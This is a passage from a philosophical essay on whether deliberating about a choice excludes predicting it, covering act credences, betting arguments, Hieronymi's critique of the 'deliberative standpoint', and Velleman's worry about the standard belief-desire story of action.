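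But Caruso's requirement seems too weak. In Cohen's example, Betty will press the left button if the neuroscientists make her more selfish and the right button if they make her less selfish, whichever she judges she has most reason to press. The decision happens in Betty, but her judgement about Oxfam and her debts has no effect on it, and she knows this. She meets Pereboom's condition only because it concerns what would happen "under normal conditions", and she believes her conditions aren't normal. Her situation is therefore much more like the room with two doors than Caruso allows.

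Cohen compares Betty to Brian, who is supervising a children's party and deciding whether to help a friend move furniture that evening. Brian knows that the party may put him in a selfish mood and that he may then fail to do what he thinks best. But unlike Betty, who thinks her judgement can't make any difference, he thinks his might still prevail. The woman with Korsgaard's device is better off than Betty in this respect, because the device works through the woman's own thinking.

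This suggests that Betty can't deliberate about which button to press, but most determinists can deliberate about most things. Even if she believes that causes beyond her control determine her action, it doesn't follow that her judgement makes no difference to what she does. If Cohen's last case is one of ordinary determinism, Betty can think that she would have pressed the other button if she had judged differently, so the case differs from the first in the way that matters. If he stipulates that her judgement makes no difference there either, the case is not one of ordinary determinism.

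### Deliberation crowds out prediction

A determinist who deliberates doesn't usually know what she will do, but she may think one option more likely than another. An act credence is the probability a deliberator gives to her taking an option she is considering. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue against act credences, and Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction.

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the thesis that deliberation crowds out self-prediction. The weak thesis is that someone who is choosing doesn't give any of her options a probability of zero or one, and the strong thesis is that she doesn't give them probabilities at all. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, accepts the strong thesis but corrects the weak one. He thinks a deliberator must regard each option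 as a serious possibility, which is compatible with giving it a probability of zero. For example, if someone tossed a fair coin forever, the share of heads could fail to settle at one half, even though the probability of that is zero.

Levi's thesis covers only the options a person is choosing between now, and anything else whose probability depends on that choice. He otherwise allows her to predict other people's choices and her own choices at other times. If Nadia is sure that her friend will be upset if and only if Nadia stays at home, the probability that the friend will be upset is also the probability that Nadia will stay at home, so on Levi's view she can't assign a probability to either.

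The dispute matters for decision theory. Richard Jeffrey's theory evaluates an action by the probabilities of its consequences given that one performs it. Such a probability is usually defined as the probability that the action and the consequence both happen, divided by the probability of the action. An agent with no credences about her own actions cannot do this division. Jeffrey's theory also assigns probabilities to all propositions, including those about what the agent will do. Levi thinks his thesis therefore rules the theory out. Rabinowicz thinks a modified version could survive, because a person can know how likely she is to hurt her back if she helps without having any view about how likely she is to help.

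Game theorists have a similar problem because they often assume that every player knows that all the players are rational. A player who knows that she is rational and can work out what it is rational to do will know what she is going to do, which the weak thesis rules out. Rabinowicz suggests assuming only that each player believes that the *others* are rational, that everyone believes this, and so on. But he doesn't know whether every result in game theory could still hold after such changes.

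### The betting argument

Spohn and Levi support their thesis with an argument about bets. Decision theorists have often measured the strength of a person's beliefs by the bets she would accept. Frank Ramsey developed this method in 1926, remarking that whenever we go to the station, we are betting that a train will run. Suppose a ticket pays 10 if a coin lands heads, and Nadia would pay up to 5 for it. Her betting rate is 5 divided by 10, or 0.5. If the ticket paid 40, she would pay up to 20, and her rate would still be 0.5. Because the rate stays the same when the payout changes, we can treat it as her credence that the coin will land heads.

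Suppose Nadia is choosing between A, which is worth 10 to her, and B, which is worth 12. Without any bets, she would choose B. Someone offers her a ticket that pays 5 if she does A. If she buys it at price *p* and does A, she ends up with 10 + 5 − *p*. This is more than 12 if *p* is less than 3, so she should be willing to pay anything below 3, which is a rate of 0.6 per unit of payout. If the ticket instead pays 20, she ends up with 10 + 20 − *p*, which is more than 12 if *p* is less than 18, so her rate rises to 0.9.

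| The ticket pays, if she does A | It is worth buying below | Betting rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 18 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 98 | 0.98 |

If the ticket pays *S*, the price limit is *S* − 2 and the rate is 1 − 2/*S*, where 2 is the amount by which Nadia prefers B to A. By choosing *S*, the seller can produce any rate between zero and one without any change in Nadia's beliefs. Unlike a ticket on a coin toss, a ticket on her own action gives her a reason to bring about the outcome it pays on. The price she will accept therefore depends on how much she would need to be paid to do A, not on how likely she thinks she is to do it.

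If a ticket on B pays 5, she can buy it at any price below 5, do B as she was going to anyway, and come out ahead. The same holds for any other payment, so her betting rate for B is always 1. If betting rates were credences, her credences in A and B would add up to at least 1.5 in every row of the table. They should add up to exactly 1, since she will do one or the other.

Levi builds his own argument on the ticket for the better option. If Nadia's betting rate for B is her credence in B, she is certain that she will do B. According to the weak thesis, A is then not one of her options, because she no longer regards it as a serious possibility. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so the only options anyone ever has are the ones it would be rational to take. But Nadia should be able to use a theory of rational choice to decide on B instead of A, and she can't if A was never an option.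 Levi concludes that a deliberator shouldn't have credences in her options that serve as betting rates. He says other act credences would be useless for deliberation, but he doesn't say that having them would be incoherent.

### Is a credence the same as a betting rate?

Rabinowicz points out that buying a ticket on A is not the same as deciding to do A. Suppose Nadia pays 17 for the ticket that pays 20. She ends up with 13 if she does A, but with 12 − 17 = −5 if she does B. Buying the ticket is better than not betting only if she is more than 94% sure that she will do A once she has it. The price limit of 18 is therefore correct only if she is certain that she will follow through. Rabinowicz thinks Spohn could justify assuming this certainty only by supposing that Nadia is certain of her own rationality. But if she is, and can work out what it is rational to do, she is certain what she will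 do, which contradicts the weak thesis.

He makes a similar objection to Levi. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but if he isn't sure that he will change lanes, he shouldn't accelerate. Similarly, Nadia may be willing to buy the ticket and do B without being willing to buy the ticket considered by itself. Levi answers that if Nadia is choosing both whether to bet and what to do, buying the ticket and doing B is a single option, and she can be confident of carrying it out if she chooses it. If we consider the bet separately from what she decides to do, we are no longer considering her as someone deliberating.

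Levi seems to be right about this, and Rabinowicz accepts that people have no true betting rates for their current options. Offering Nadia a bet on A gives her a reason to do A and so makes her more likely to do it, which means no bet can measure how likely she thought it was before the offer. For an action next month, one could imagine offering her a bet that she would immediately forget, so that it couldn't influence her when the time came. But if she has to decide on the bet and the action at the same moment, she can't forget the bet before choosing how to act.

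Rabinowicz denies that Nadia therefore has no credence. If a thermometer warms the water it is measuring, the water still had a temperature beforehand. He also describes an arrangement that could in theory reveal an act credence without changing it. Nadia commits herself to a bet on A without knowing whether she will have to buy the ticket or sell it. Suppose her credence in A is 0.3 and the ticket pays 10 if she does A. At a price of 3, buying and selling are both worth nothing on average, so she has no reason to refuse. At a price of 5, she would gain 2 on average by selling but lose 2 by buying. If she judges the commitment by the worse of these averages, she will refuse it. She accepts only the price that matches her credence, and because she doesn't know which side she will be on, the commitment gives her no motive to do A or to avoid it. Rabinowicz admits that people are hardly ever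 in such complete ignorance, so this is not a practical way to measure credences. But it shows that an act credence could have some connection with betting.

Levi says that his argument always depended on equating credences with betting rates. So the argument succeeds, but its conclusion is narrower than the slogan. It shows that this way of defining and measuring belief fails for beliefs about what one is now deciding to do.

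### What could an act credence be for?

Spohn's simpler argument doesn't depend on betting. Someone who is deciding takes the option she likes best, no matter how likely she thinks she is to take it. Since act credences have no role in the decision, there is no point in attributing them to her.

But even if act credences had no role, Nadia wouldn't necessarily lose them. Before deliberating, she thought she was 80% likely to back out, based on her record. When she starts deliberating, she still remembers that record and has learned nothing that casts doubt on it. Rabinowicz also thinks act credences can be useful. If an option looks unattractive and Nadia thinks she is very unlikely to choose it, she can save time by not thinking about it much.

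Someone's beliefs about what they will choose can affect what it is best to do. For example, a man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death has already gone to the city where he predicts the man will be, and his predictions are very reliable. The more the man inclines towards staying in Damascus, the more likely he thinks it is that Death is waiting there, and the better fleeing to Aleppo looks. But as he inclines towards Aleppo, Damascus starts to look safer. It is hard to explain why his deliberation swings back and forth unless he has some estimate of what he is going to do.

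Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, goes further and argues that deliberation requires beliefs about one's own decisions. He agrees with Spohn that these beliefs don't justify any action. It would be absurd to reason "I'll probably do A, so I should do A." But he thinks they help cause a person to act. As A comes to look better than the alternatives, she becomes more confident that she will decide on A, and when she is certain, she has made her decision. Brian Skyrms has proposed a step-by-step model of the same general kind.

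One might object that this is wishful thinking, because the person becomes more confident without any new evidence about what she will do. Joyce, following David Velleman, answers that such a belief is self-fulfilling. Her confidence that she will decide on A helps cause her to do so, and the belief thereby provides its own evidence. Joyce later concludes that a person who regards herself as free may, while deliberating, ignore any evidence she already had about what she is likely to do. He calls this evidential autonomy.

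Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, rejects the thesis altogether. He objects that it would leave gaps in people's credences whenever they deliberated, which would be a problem for the standard theory of how evidence should change credences. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, quote several of his examples. Suppose you think there is an even chance that you will order red wine tonight. If the thesis is true, your credence disappears when you pick up the wine list and returns when you order, and evidence explains neither change. Or suppose you study an unnamed person's circumstances, estimate how likely she is to choose each of her options, and then discover that she is you. It would be odd if your estimates had to disappear then. You would expect to know more about your own choice than a stranger does, since you also know your own inclinations.

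### Finding what is right in the thesis

Liu and Price reply that gaps in a person's credences are ordinary. Until lunchtime, Miss Marple was 75% confident that the butler did it. Over lunch she learned something important, and she is still working out what it means. She is between credences, so it would be misleading to say that she is 75% confident, and there may be no other number to give. If deliberating is also a way of updating one's view, gaps during deliberation would be unsurprising too.

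This answers the complaint that gaps are intolerable, but Miss Marple has new evidence to consider, and Nadia doesn't get any merely by starting to deliberate. Liu and Price recognise the difference and try to explain it with an idea from Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believed yesterday that it would rain, you try to remember your state of mind, but if they ask whether you believe it is raining now, you look out of the window. Philosophers call this transparency, because you answer the question about your belief by looking "through" the belief to what it is about. Moran thinks something similar happens with action. If someone asks Nadia what she is going to do on Saturday, and she hasn't decided, she normally answers by considering what to do.

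Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest house owner who asks you at breakfast whether you will have toast today and whether you expect to order toast tomorrow. You can answer the second question by predicting what you will do. After a week in which your predictions are wrong, she asks sarcastically whether you will have toast today and whether you *expect* to order toast today. The question about your expectations now seems to add nothing, because you will settle it by ordering or not ordering.

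In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), Liu and Price use this idea to argue that Joyce and Levi hardly disagree. Joyce thinks an intention includes a belief about what one will do, while Ramsey and Levi reserve the word "belief" for states that are governed by evidence in the normal way. In terms of Anscombe's example, the dispute is about whether a shopping list that the shopper is sure to follow also counts as a record of what he will buy. Both sides agree that the shopper doesn't write his list by predicting his purchases. Liu and Price think this shared point, which Joyce expresses as evidential autonomy, is the correct part of the thesis. They think Joyce puts it too weakly when he says a deliberator *may* ignore earlier evidence about what she will do, because in their view she has stopped asking the question to which that evidence is relevant.

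Transparency is a plausible account of how people normally know what they are about to do, but it is less plausible that it excludes every other source of this knowledge. The man with the mystery novel may decide to stop at the end of the chapter and still doubt that he will, given how the evening has gone. Liu and Price allow for predictions that come from outside the deliberator, as when her phone estimates how likely she is to order toast. They say that the phone isn't part of the agent, because it takes no responsibility for her decision. But the man with the novel can make this kind of prediction himself, because he remembers that he kept reading after each of the last three chapters.

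### Resolving to do something difficult

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova accepts Hájek's objections to the claim that deliberation destroys act credences, but thinks he overlooks why anyone would want to separate deliberation from prediction. In an example she takes from Berislav Marušić, you are considering whether to run a marathon, which would mean months of training, and you have kept only about 30% of your past resolutions to exercise. If you believe you will go through with it, you seem to be ignoring the evidence, but if you believe you probably won't, it is hard to see how you could sincerely resolve to do it. The same problem arises for people who marry or give up smoking. Vavova points out that it also affects women considering a career in philosophy, where they hold an estimated 16.6% of full-time jobs.

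She compares this with a case in which you would certainly keep up the training but could enter the race only by winning a lottery, with a 30% chance of success. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on your running in both cases. But unlike winning the lottery, keeping up the training is something you can decide to do. If you treated your resolution like a lottery ticket, you would be mistaken about what is up to you, and you might bring about the failure you had predicted. Hájek asks why you would be denying your agency by making the same calculation as the bookmaker. Vavova answers that the bookmaker ignores your agency too, but this does no harm, because the bookmaker isn't the one deciding whether to run.

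Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't prevent it. Statistics remain relevant to someone making a choice because they show how difficult the chosen action would be. A long-term smoker who ignores them may try to quit during a stressful month with nobody to support him. To use the statistics, he has to have some attitude towards his chances of quitting, so he can't simply have no credence about whether he will succeed.

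It is less clear what the attitude should be. Vavova suggests that since keeping a resolution is up to you, you might be justified in being more than 30% confident that you will keep it. She admits that this conflicts with the principle that your credence should match the objective chance when you know it. Another difficulty is that keeping your earlier resolutions was also up to you, and you kept only 30% of them, so the figure already takes this into account. She also suggests that a poor record is weaker evidence about a decision than the odds are about a lottery. This seems more promising, because you can change what made you fail before. If you find a training partner this time, your record is weaker evidence of what will happen.

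Nadia can use her own record in the same way. She tends to back out when she has a deadline, so she has a reason to finish her report by Friday night, and perhaps to tell her friend to ask someone else as well. Expecting that she will probably back out helps her decide what to promise and how to prepare, but it would be a poor excuse for backing out.

### What this implies about the deliberative standpoint

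Only a modest version of the thesis is defensible. Predicting can't take the place of deciding, and a deliberator can't treat her estimate of what she will do as, by itself, a reason for doing it. She can still believe in determinism, provided she believes her judgement affects what she does. She can also know how she has chosen before, and can even have a credence that she will take a given option, as long as she treats that credence as open to revision by her own decision. The deliberative standpoint therefore excludes very few beliefs and mainly limits how a deliberator can use the ones she has.

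These limits apply to one person, and only while she is making a particular choice. An observer can describe them, and they don't require her to have a kind of freedom he couldn't detect. He can say that Nadia's estimate of what she will do plays no part in her comparison of the options, and that once she has decided, her confidence about Saturday comes mostly from her decision and no longer from her record. These are claims about what causes what in Nadia, so a functional account could include them, whether we describe her as taking up a separate standpoint or, like Hieronymi, as answering a different question.

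Liu and Price use two imaginary creatures to show that an inability to predict one's own choice can have a very simple cause. Both creatures choose at random whether to go left or right. One tosses a coin inside its body and can estimate how the coin will land while it is in the air. The other has to unplug its central processor and toss that, so it can't estimate anything until someone plugs the processor back in. The second creature can't predict its own choice while making it, but only because of how it is built, and it never considers a reason for going left or right. An engineer could also produce this inability by writing a program that always does the opposite of what it predicts. Being unable to predict one's own choice is therefore not enough to give something a deliberative standpoint.

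## Are there two standpoints, or only two kinds of question?

Philosophers who speak of a deliberative standpoint usually think that a person who stops predicting her behaviour and starts deciding what to do takes up a different position towards herself, from which she may lose sight of her predictions. Pamela Hieronymi thinks this picture causes more confusion than it removes. In her view, the person merely turns from one question to another, and she can use her answer to the predictive question when she answers the practical one.

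### Two routes to the same view of the future

A tennis player may expect to lose tomorrow's match because her opponent is better, or because she has decided to lose on purpose. In the draft paper *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) credits the British philosopher Stuart Hampshire with the idea that these are two ways of reaching the same view of the future.

Hampshire thought the difference showed where human freedom lies. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he held that when people say what they believe or intend, they partly record a decision, which is distinct from any fact about them. In a 1958 article quoted in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* (White, 2020), Hampshire and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart go further and argue that a man who claims he can predict his own actions with certainty from his past behaviour implies that those actions are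 to some degree involuntary.

In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, Richard Moran (2004) distinguishes two ways of knowing one's own mind. We answer theoretical questions about our state of mind by discovering what is already there, and deliberative questions by making up our minds. Someone who walks into the kitchen and forgets why is asking a theoretical question when she wonders what she was about to do. If she gives up and wonders what to do now, her question is deliberative.

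Transparency belongs to the deliberative route. You can find out whether you believe the neighbours own a dog by thinking about the neighbours, which is puzzling because their dog and your state of mind are different subjects. Moran (2004), in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, answers that you are entitled to do this as long as your view of the reasons determines what you believe. Sometimes it doesn't. A man with a phobia of spiders can't find out whether he is afraid by considering whether spiders are dangerous, because he will be afraid whatever he concludes.

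In *The Encounter with Nothingness*, an extract from his book *Being and Nothingness*, Jean-Paul Sartre describes a gambler who has to decide whether to gamble, but tries to learn the answer from a fact about himself. The man has sincerely resolved never to gamble again. When he approaches the gaming table the next day, he looks to his resolution for help. He thought he had put a barrier between himself and gambling, but he finds only the memory of having felt strongly about it. If the resolution is to help him, he has to make it again, by bringing back to mind the ruin he was facing and his family's disappointment.

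The man's wife could reasonably treat his resolution as evidence that he will stay away from the table. He can't rely on it in the same way, because it is good evidence only while he stands by it, and he now has to decide whether to stand by it. Cases like this make talk of standpoints attractive, because the same resolution is a fact about him from her position and a commitment from his, and he goes wrong by treating it as only a fact. Sartre calls this evasion "bad faith". Moran describes it as substituting the demands of one stance for those of the other, or shifting between them to escape both.

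### What Hieronymi accepts and what she rejects

Hieronymi agrees that no prediction amounts to a decision. In her variation on Korsgaard's device, neuroscientists put a chip in your brain and tell you they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, but believing them doesn't get you out of your chair. To get you to walk intentionally, rather than just move your legs for you, they have to make you decide to walk.

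Hieronymi distinguishes the tennis player's two questions, whether she will lose and whether to lose, by the kind of reason that bears on each. Evidence bears on the first, and considerations for or against acting bear on the second. The first can be asked about anybody, but the second isn't about anybody, and settling it produces an intention. The intention also gives the player a view of her future, which Hieronymi thinks she is entitled to unless something shows that she can't rely on herself.

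Hieronymi thinks the metaphor of standpoints encourages people to go further and say that someone who is deciding can or must ignore predictions about herself, though such predictions are often useful. The tennis player might throw the match *because* she predicts she will lose anyway and wants to save her strength. The metaphor also encourages the claim that nobody can reasonably decide something she already regards as certain, at least without changing her standpoint. This claim resembles the weak version of the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction, and most of Hieronymi's argument is against it.

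### Certain but undecided

Philosophers who write about predicting one's own decisions usually discuss people who expect to fail. Hieronymi begins instead with what she calls happy cases, in which someone predicts that she will do what she wants herself to do. For example, a woman may be certain that she will marry her partner and still have to decide to do so.

An opponent could reply that this woman is certain only because she has already decided. In working out why she will marry him, she goes through her reasons for doing so and makes up her mind. Hieronymi accepts that this can happen, so she looks for a case in which the certainty comes from somebody else. Suppose you are considering adopting a child. Your best friend is confident that you will, and you trust her judgement of you completely. You still haven't decided, because you don't yet see the reasons as she says you will, but gradually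 you come to see them that way. If the opponent is right, you have to set your friend's prediction aside before you can decide. Hieronymi thinks it is more natural to suppose that your confidence in the prediction grows as you get closer to a decision, because you see how well your friend knows you.

This also matters for decisions that depend on later ones. A witness might agree to testify partly because she is sure she will tell the truth on the stand. Her prediction about herself is then one of her reasons for agreeing, and there seems to be nothing wrong with that.

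Hieronymi suspects that people who find such cases impossible are confusing what is certain with what is impervious to their efforts. You will die one day whatever you decide, so it makes no sense to decide whether to, only to plan around it. The decision is pointless because it can't affect the outcome, not because the outcome is certain. If you had a genetic condition with a 30% chance of developing into a terminal illness, and nothing you did affected that chance, deciding whether to develop the illness would be just as pointless, even though the outcome is uncertain. The adoption is certain but not impervious to your efforts. You are sure it will happen partly because you are sure you will decide on it, and it wouldn't happen if you sat back and waited.

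One might object that deciding whether to adopt means regarding two futures as open. Hieronymi answers that the future has to be open only in the sense that it depends on your decision. You needn't seriously entertain the alternative, any more than you entertain the possibility that two times two isn't four when you settle whether it is. The comparison with arithmetic isn't very convincing, since people who are thinking about adoption normally compare life with the child and life without. But they can do this by asking what *would* happen if they decided against it, which doesn't require them to think that they might.

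The example shows that a person can decide to do something while being certain, in the ordinary sense, that she will do it. This is enough to refute Hampshire and Hart, since nobody would call the adoption involuntary. The example does not extend to certainty in the sense of a probability of one. Not adopting would then have a probability of zero, and Jeffrey's decision theory would have to divide by zero to evaluate that option. A friend's testimony would rarely justify so much confidence anyway.

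Hieronymi's other main example is more doubtful. You have trouble keeping up your morning walks, so you pay the neuroscientists to ensure that you decide to take one at 7:30 every day. One morning it is cold and the coffee is warm, and you decide to stay on the couch. You remain confident that the scientists will change your mind, and at 7:30 you think "eh, fine" and go. Hieronymi thinks you can decide to stay without first losing your confidence in them.

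Whether she is right seems to depend on how the chip works. If it makes you see more clearly what is good about walking, you decide on the basis of your reasons, as you did about the adoption. But suppose you believe that you will decide to walk whatever you think of the reasons. Your walking still depends on your decision, but your decision is impervious to your judgement. You are then much like Cohen's Betty, who could wait to find out which button she would press but could hardly deliberate about it. So Hieronymi's distinction between the certain and the impervious is a good one, but it has to apply to the decision as well as the outcome.

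### Expecting to decide badly

In the unhappy cases, people predict that they will not do what they want themselves to do. The best-known example is Professor Procrastinate, from a 1986 paper by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. An editor has invited him to write a review. He has strong reasons to write it, but he knows from experience that if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never finish.

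Hieronymi thinks Procrastinate is in trouble because his evidence points to one future and his reasons for acting point to another, and only one of them can happen. Using a prediction about himself in deciding what to do isn't enough to cause this trouble, since the truthful witness does that too without difficulty. A detective with strong evidence both for and against the butler's guilt can suspend judgement, but Procrastinate can only put off his decision for a while, because eventually there will either be a review or not.

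Procrastinate's best response would be to find a way to get the review written, perhaps by betting a colleague that he will finish it. Even then, he would be treating his later decision as something to guard against, when he ought to be able to settle the matter now. Hieronymi regards this as ordinary weakness of will. If he can't find a way, he could still accept and resolve to defy the prediction. Defiance made sense for Oedipus, who heard from the oracle that he would kill his father, because his resolve never wavered and the Fates had to deceive him. But Procrastinate's resolve is what is in doubt, so he should decline.

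White has a similar example. It would be best to call your mother on Mother's Day and be kind to her, but you know that you will probably say something cruel once you are on the phone. White thinks you should send an email instead. He contrasts this with Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets and is almost certain to eventually reveal an embarrassing one that a friend has told him. Pierre reveals it now, when it will impress the popular crowd. In another version, he reveals it now because he expects that he would otherwise let it out later, when it would do far more damage to his friend's reputation. Both Pierres betray their friend because of a prediction about themselves, but only the one who wants to impress people seems to be making an excuse.

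Calculating expected value doesn't explain the difference, because if the secret is going to come out anyway, it is better for it to come out when Pierre can gain something. White's explanation compares three courses of action: keeping the secret for good, telling it now, and telling it later. Impressing the crowd is a reason to tell now rather than later, but it is also a reason to tell now rather than never, and in that comparison loyalty outweighs it. Protecting the friend's reputation is a reason to tell now rather than later, but not a reason to tell now rather than never. White proposes that only considerations like the friend's reputation, which don't compete with the best course, can justify settling for the second best. He calls this an anti-opportunism constraint, because it stops people from profiting from their own expected failures. It applies to unselfish motives too, so Pierre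 may not tell the secret to cheer someone up.

Hieronymi agrees with White about both Pierres but explains the fault slightly differently. White thinks Pierre takes the wrong attitude to a flaw in his character by treating it as an opportunity. Hieronymi thinks it is enough to say that Pierre is acting on a bad reason. He knows it would be wrong to betray his friend later for popularity or relief, and he avoids doing so by betraying his friend now for the same sort of reason.

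Hieronymi's version is simpler because it doesn't mention Pierre's attitude to himself, but that attitude may matter in other cases. White describes Patty, who is trying to give up smoking but keeps an almost full pack to save $10 if she relapses. Saving money doesn't compete with giving up smoking, so the anti-opportunism constraint allows it. Patty would presumably also value thrift if she could count on herself, so Hieronymi's version doesn't clearly rule it out either. Yet Patty doesn't seem to be taking her own attempt seriously, since she keeps cigarettes within reach. White is unsure whether this calls for a further constraint, because it may be enough to say that the better chance of quitting she would get by throwing the pack away is worth more than $10.

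### Is it evasive to predict what is up to you?

Berislav Marušić takes a stricter view, which White discusses. Marušić accuses people of "epistemic evasion" if they use evidence to settle whether they will do something that is up to them, when they should be considering the reasons for and against doing it. He thinks they treat the matter as if it were not up to them. White replies that when you predict that you will be cruel to your mother, you imply only that you can't settle the matter *now*, before the call. You can still accept that you will decide what to say and be responsible for it.

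Marušić doesn't think people should ignore their records. In *Agency and Evidence*, he and Schwenkler return to the marathon example, with a runner who has an 80% chance of running the race. Like Vavova, they treat such a figure as a sign of difficulty. The runner may respond by joining a training group, or by watching *Chariots of Fire* the week before so that she won't be tempted to stay in bed. But they think she shouldn't base a prediction on the figure, because she would then have to say "I will run the marathon, though there is a 20% chance that I won't", which they regard as incoherent.

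Marušić and Schwenkler explain this by what the reasoning is supposed to do. Someone predicting an election tries to reach a conclusion that reflects the facts, and the facts don't depend on her reasoning. When the runner decides to enter the marathon, her reasoning is supposed to *make* her conclusion true, so they think she doesn't need adequate evidence for it. They use the same idea to explain why her decision can be conditional on some things and not on others. She can decide to run unless she injures her ankle, because an injury would give her a reason not to run. But she can't seriously make her decision conditional on whether she feels like sleeping in, because merely wanting to stay in bed gives her no reason to stay there.

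Hieronymi thinks evidence of weakness can both help a person plan and support a prediction. She adds that "difficulty" is the wrong word for Procrastinate's problem. Writing the review might be his least troublesome option if he could count on himself to do it, but he can't.

She seems to be right about Procrastinate. To know whether to decline, he needs some idea of how likely he is to finish, not just how hard it would be. Marušić and Schwenkler also weaken their own position by conceding that the 20% chance of failure prevents the runner from *knowing* that she will run, even if she has decided to and does. If it can prevent her from knowing this, it bears on what she should believe about her future as well as on how she should train.

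### What a defender of standpoints can say

Much of this criticism doesn't apply to Moran's view. In his replies, he denies that taking a third-person view of oneself is always an evasion of responsibility. A man with a phobia may need to take one to manage his fear. So Moran can agree that Procrastinate should decline the invitation. If what we learn from one standpoint can inform the other, part of the dispute is only about the word "standpoint".

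"Stance" may be a misleading word for what Moran describes. In *Knowing One's Own Desires*, Webber (2016) points out that when you consider whether the neighbours own a dog, you are thinking about the neighbours and taking no stance towards your own mind. He adds that different attitudes are transparent to different questions. Asking whether you will go to the cinema tonight gives you a prediction, so to find out what you intend, you have to ask whether *to* go. This supports Hieronymi's view. Corbi (2007) also doubts that there are two evenly matched attitudes, and argues that important parts of what Moran describes as their interplay take place within the deliberative one.

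A better defence compares the person deciding with an adviser. Nadia's sister can consider every reason for and against Nadia's helping her friend move, and give each the weight that Nadia gives it. The sister ends up with an opinion about what Nadia should do, whereas Nadia ends up with an intention. Since both used the same reasons, the reasons can't be what distinguishes deciding from advising.

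Hieronymi could answer that the sister is asking whether Nadia *should* help, and that only Nadia can ask whether *to* help. But then the same reasons bear on both questions, and the questions differ in who can settle them and in what settling them does. In a footnote, Hieronymi says she is tempted to think that answering the practical question means committing oneself to bringing about a change in the world. A defender of standpoints can say that "the deliberative standpoint" need only mean the position of the person whose answer commits her. In that position, Nadia can know as much about herself as her sister does, and she needn't ignore any of it.

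### Employing a reason

Two questions are easier to account for functionally than two standpoints. An observer could describe one process in Nadia that turns evidence into beliefs about what will happen, and another that turns considerations for and against her options into intentions. The second process could use beliefs from the first as considerations, as happens with the witness and Procrastinate. The observer would have to add that only the second process commits Nadia to anything, but he could try to explain this by the effects of intentions. But Hieronymi traces the metaphor of standpoints to Kant, who tried to reconcile science with freedom by arguing that the methods of science can't give us knowledge of the rational will. Someone who adopted that argument along with the metaphor would already have ruled out a functional account.

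Hieronymi relies heavily on the idea of employing a reason, and uses it to explain how someone can give in to a temptation he saw coming. The man with the mystery novel believes that his conference paper gives him the stronger reason, but he decides to read on because the story is exciting. In Hieronymi's terms, the reasons he *recognises* when he forms a belief about what he should do are not the reasons he *employs* when he decides, so he is divided without having moved to another standpoint.

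According to Hieronymi, to employ a consideration is to treat it as counting for or against something while settling what to do. This doesn't require believing that it counts, but being caused to act by the thought of it isn't enough. Suppose Nadia's friend rings to ask for an answer. Nadia remembers her deadline, panics and blurts out "yes". The thought of the deadline helped to cause her answer, but the deadline wasn't her reason for agreeing. If she had calmly declined because of the deadline, she would have employed it as a reason. An account in terms of questions takes this difference for granted.

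Moran thinks we can assume that people act for reasons without first settling how the brain makes this possible or what reasons ultimately are. If he is right, the dispute about standpoints doesn't prevent a functionalist from trying to explain what employing a reason consists in. But even if we replace standpoints with questions, the functionalist still has to say how the thought of the deadline must lead to Nadia's answer for the deadline to be her reason for giving it.

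## Can the agent's part in action be played by mental states?

When Nadia panicked about her deadline and blurted out "yes", something in her mind caused her to speak, but she seems to have had little part in it. David Velleman thinks the usual account of action gives people just as little part in what they do even when they act calmly. In his 1992 paper "What Happens When Someone Acts?", he describes what he calls the standard story, the belief-desire model with an intention added. The desire and the belief justify the action and cause an intention to perform it, and the intention causes the person's body to move. Velleman complains that in this story "nobody—that is, no person—does anything" (quoted in Clarke, *Free Will, Agent Causation, and “Disappearing Agents”*), and that the person is just the place where these events happen.

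Velleman accepts that events and states do all the causing. He looks among them for something that does what we ordinarily say the person does, rather than concluding that an agent is something in addition to her mental states.

### The climber and the addict

In "Freedom to Act" (1973), Davidson described a case in which a desire and a belief cause the movement they would justify, yet nobody acts. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. Philosophers call this deviant causation, because the desire and the belief cause the movement by the wrong route. The belief-desire model rules it out by requiring them to cause behaviour "in the right way", but it is hard to say what the right way is. Excluding nerves isn't enough. In an example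 from Jennifer Hornsby's *Agency and Alienation* (2004), a man tries to raise his arm, and a neuroscientist intervenes between the attempt and the movement. The arm goes up because the man tried to raise it, but if anyone raised it, the neuroscientist did.

This difficulty also arises for things that aren't agents. Clarke imagines a wizard who, provoked by the sight of water near a lump of sugar, dissolves the sugar by magic. The sugar dissolves because the water is there, but the water hasn't exercised its power to dissolve things. So it is also hard to define the right way for water to cause sugar to dissolve, yet nobody infers that water's power is something beyond its chemistry.

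Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug, but he also wants to stay clean, and he wants this second desire to be the one that moves him. The craving is stronger, and he injects the drug because he wants it and knows how to get it into his body. Unlike the climber, he moves deliberately and with some skill, so the causal route from his desire to his action seems normal. Yet Frankfurt describes him as a helpless bystander to the forces that move him.

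Velleman adds a case without compulsion. He imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend's remarks provoke him, his replies get sharper, and they part in anger. He later realises that weeks of accumulated grievances had already led him to decide to end the friendship. His desires caused a decision and the decision caused his behaviour, just as in the standard story, but he feels that his resentment was speaking, not he.

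The addict and the angry friend act, but the climber doesn't act at all. Velleman concedes that the standard story gives sufficient conditions for ordinary action. That may be all that philosophers such as Christian List and Philip Pettit need, since they want an account of agency that covers groups. Velleman asks what the story leaves out of "full-blooded" human action, in which the person takes a full part. A better definition of "the right way" might rule out the climber's case, but it wouldn't answer this question.

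### Finding something to do the agent's work

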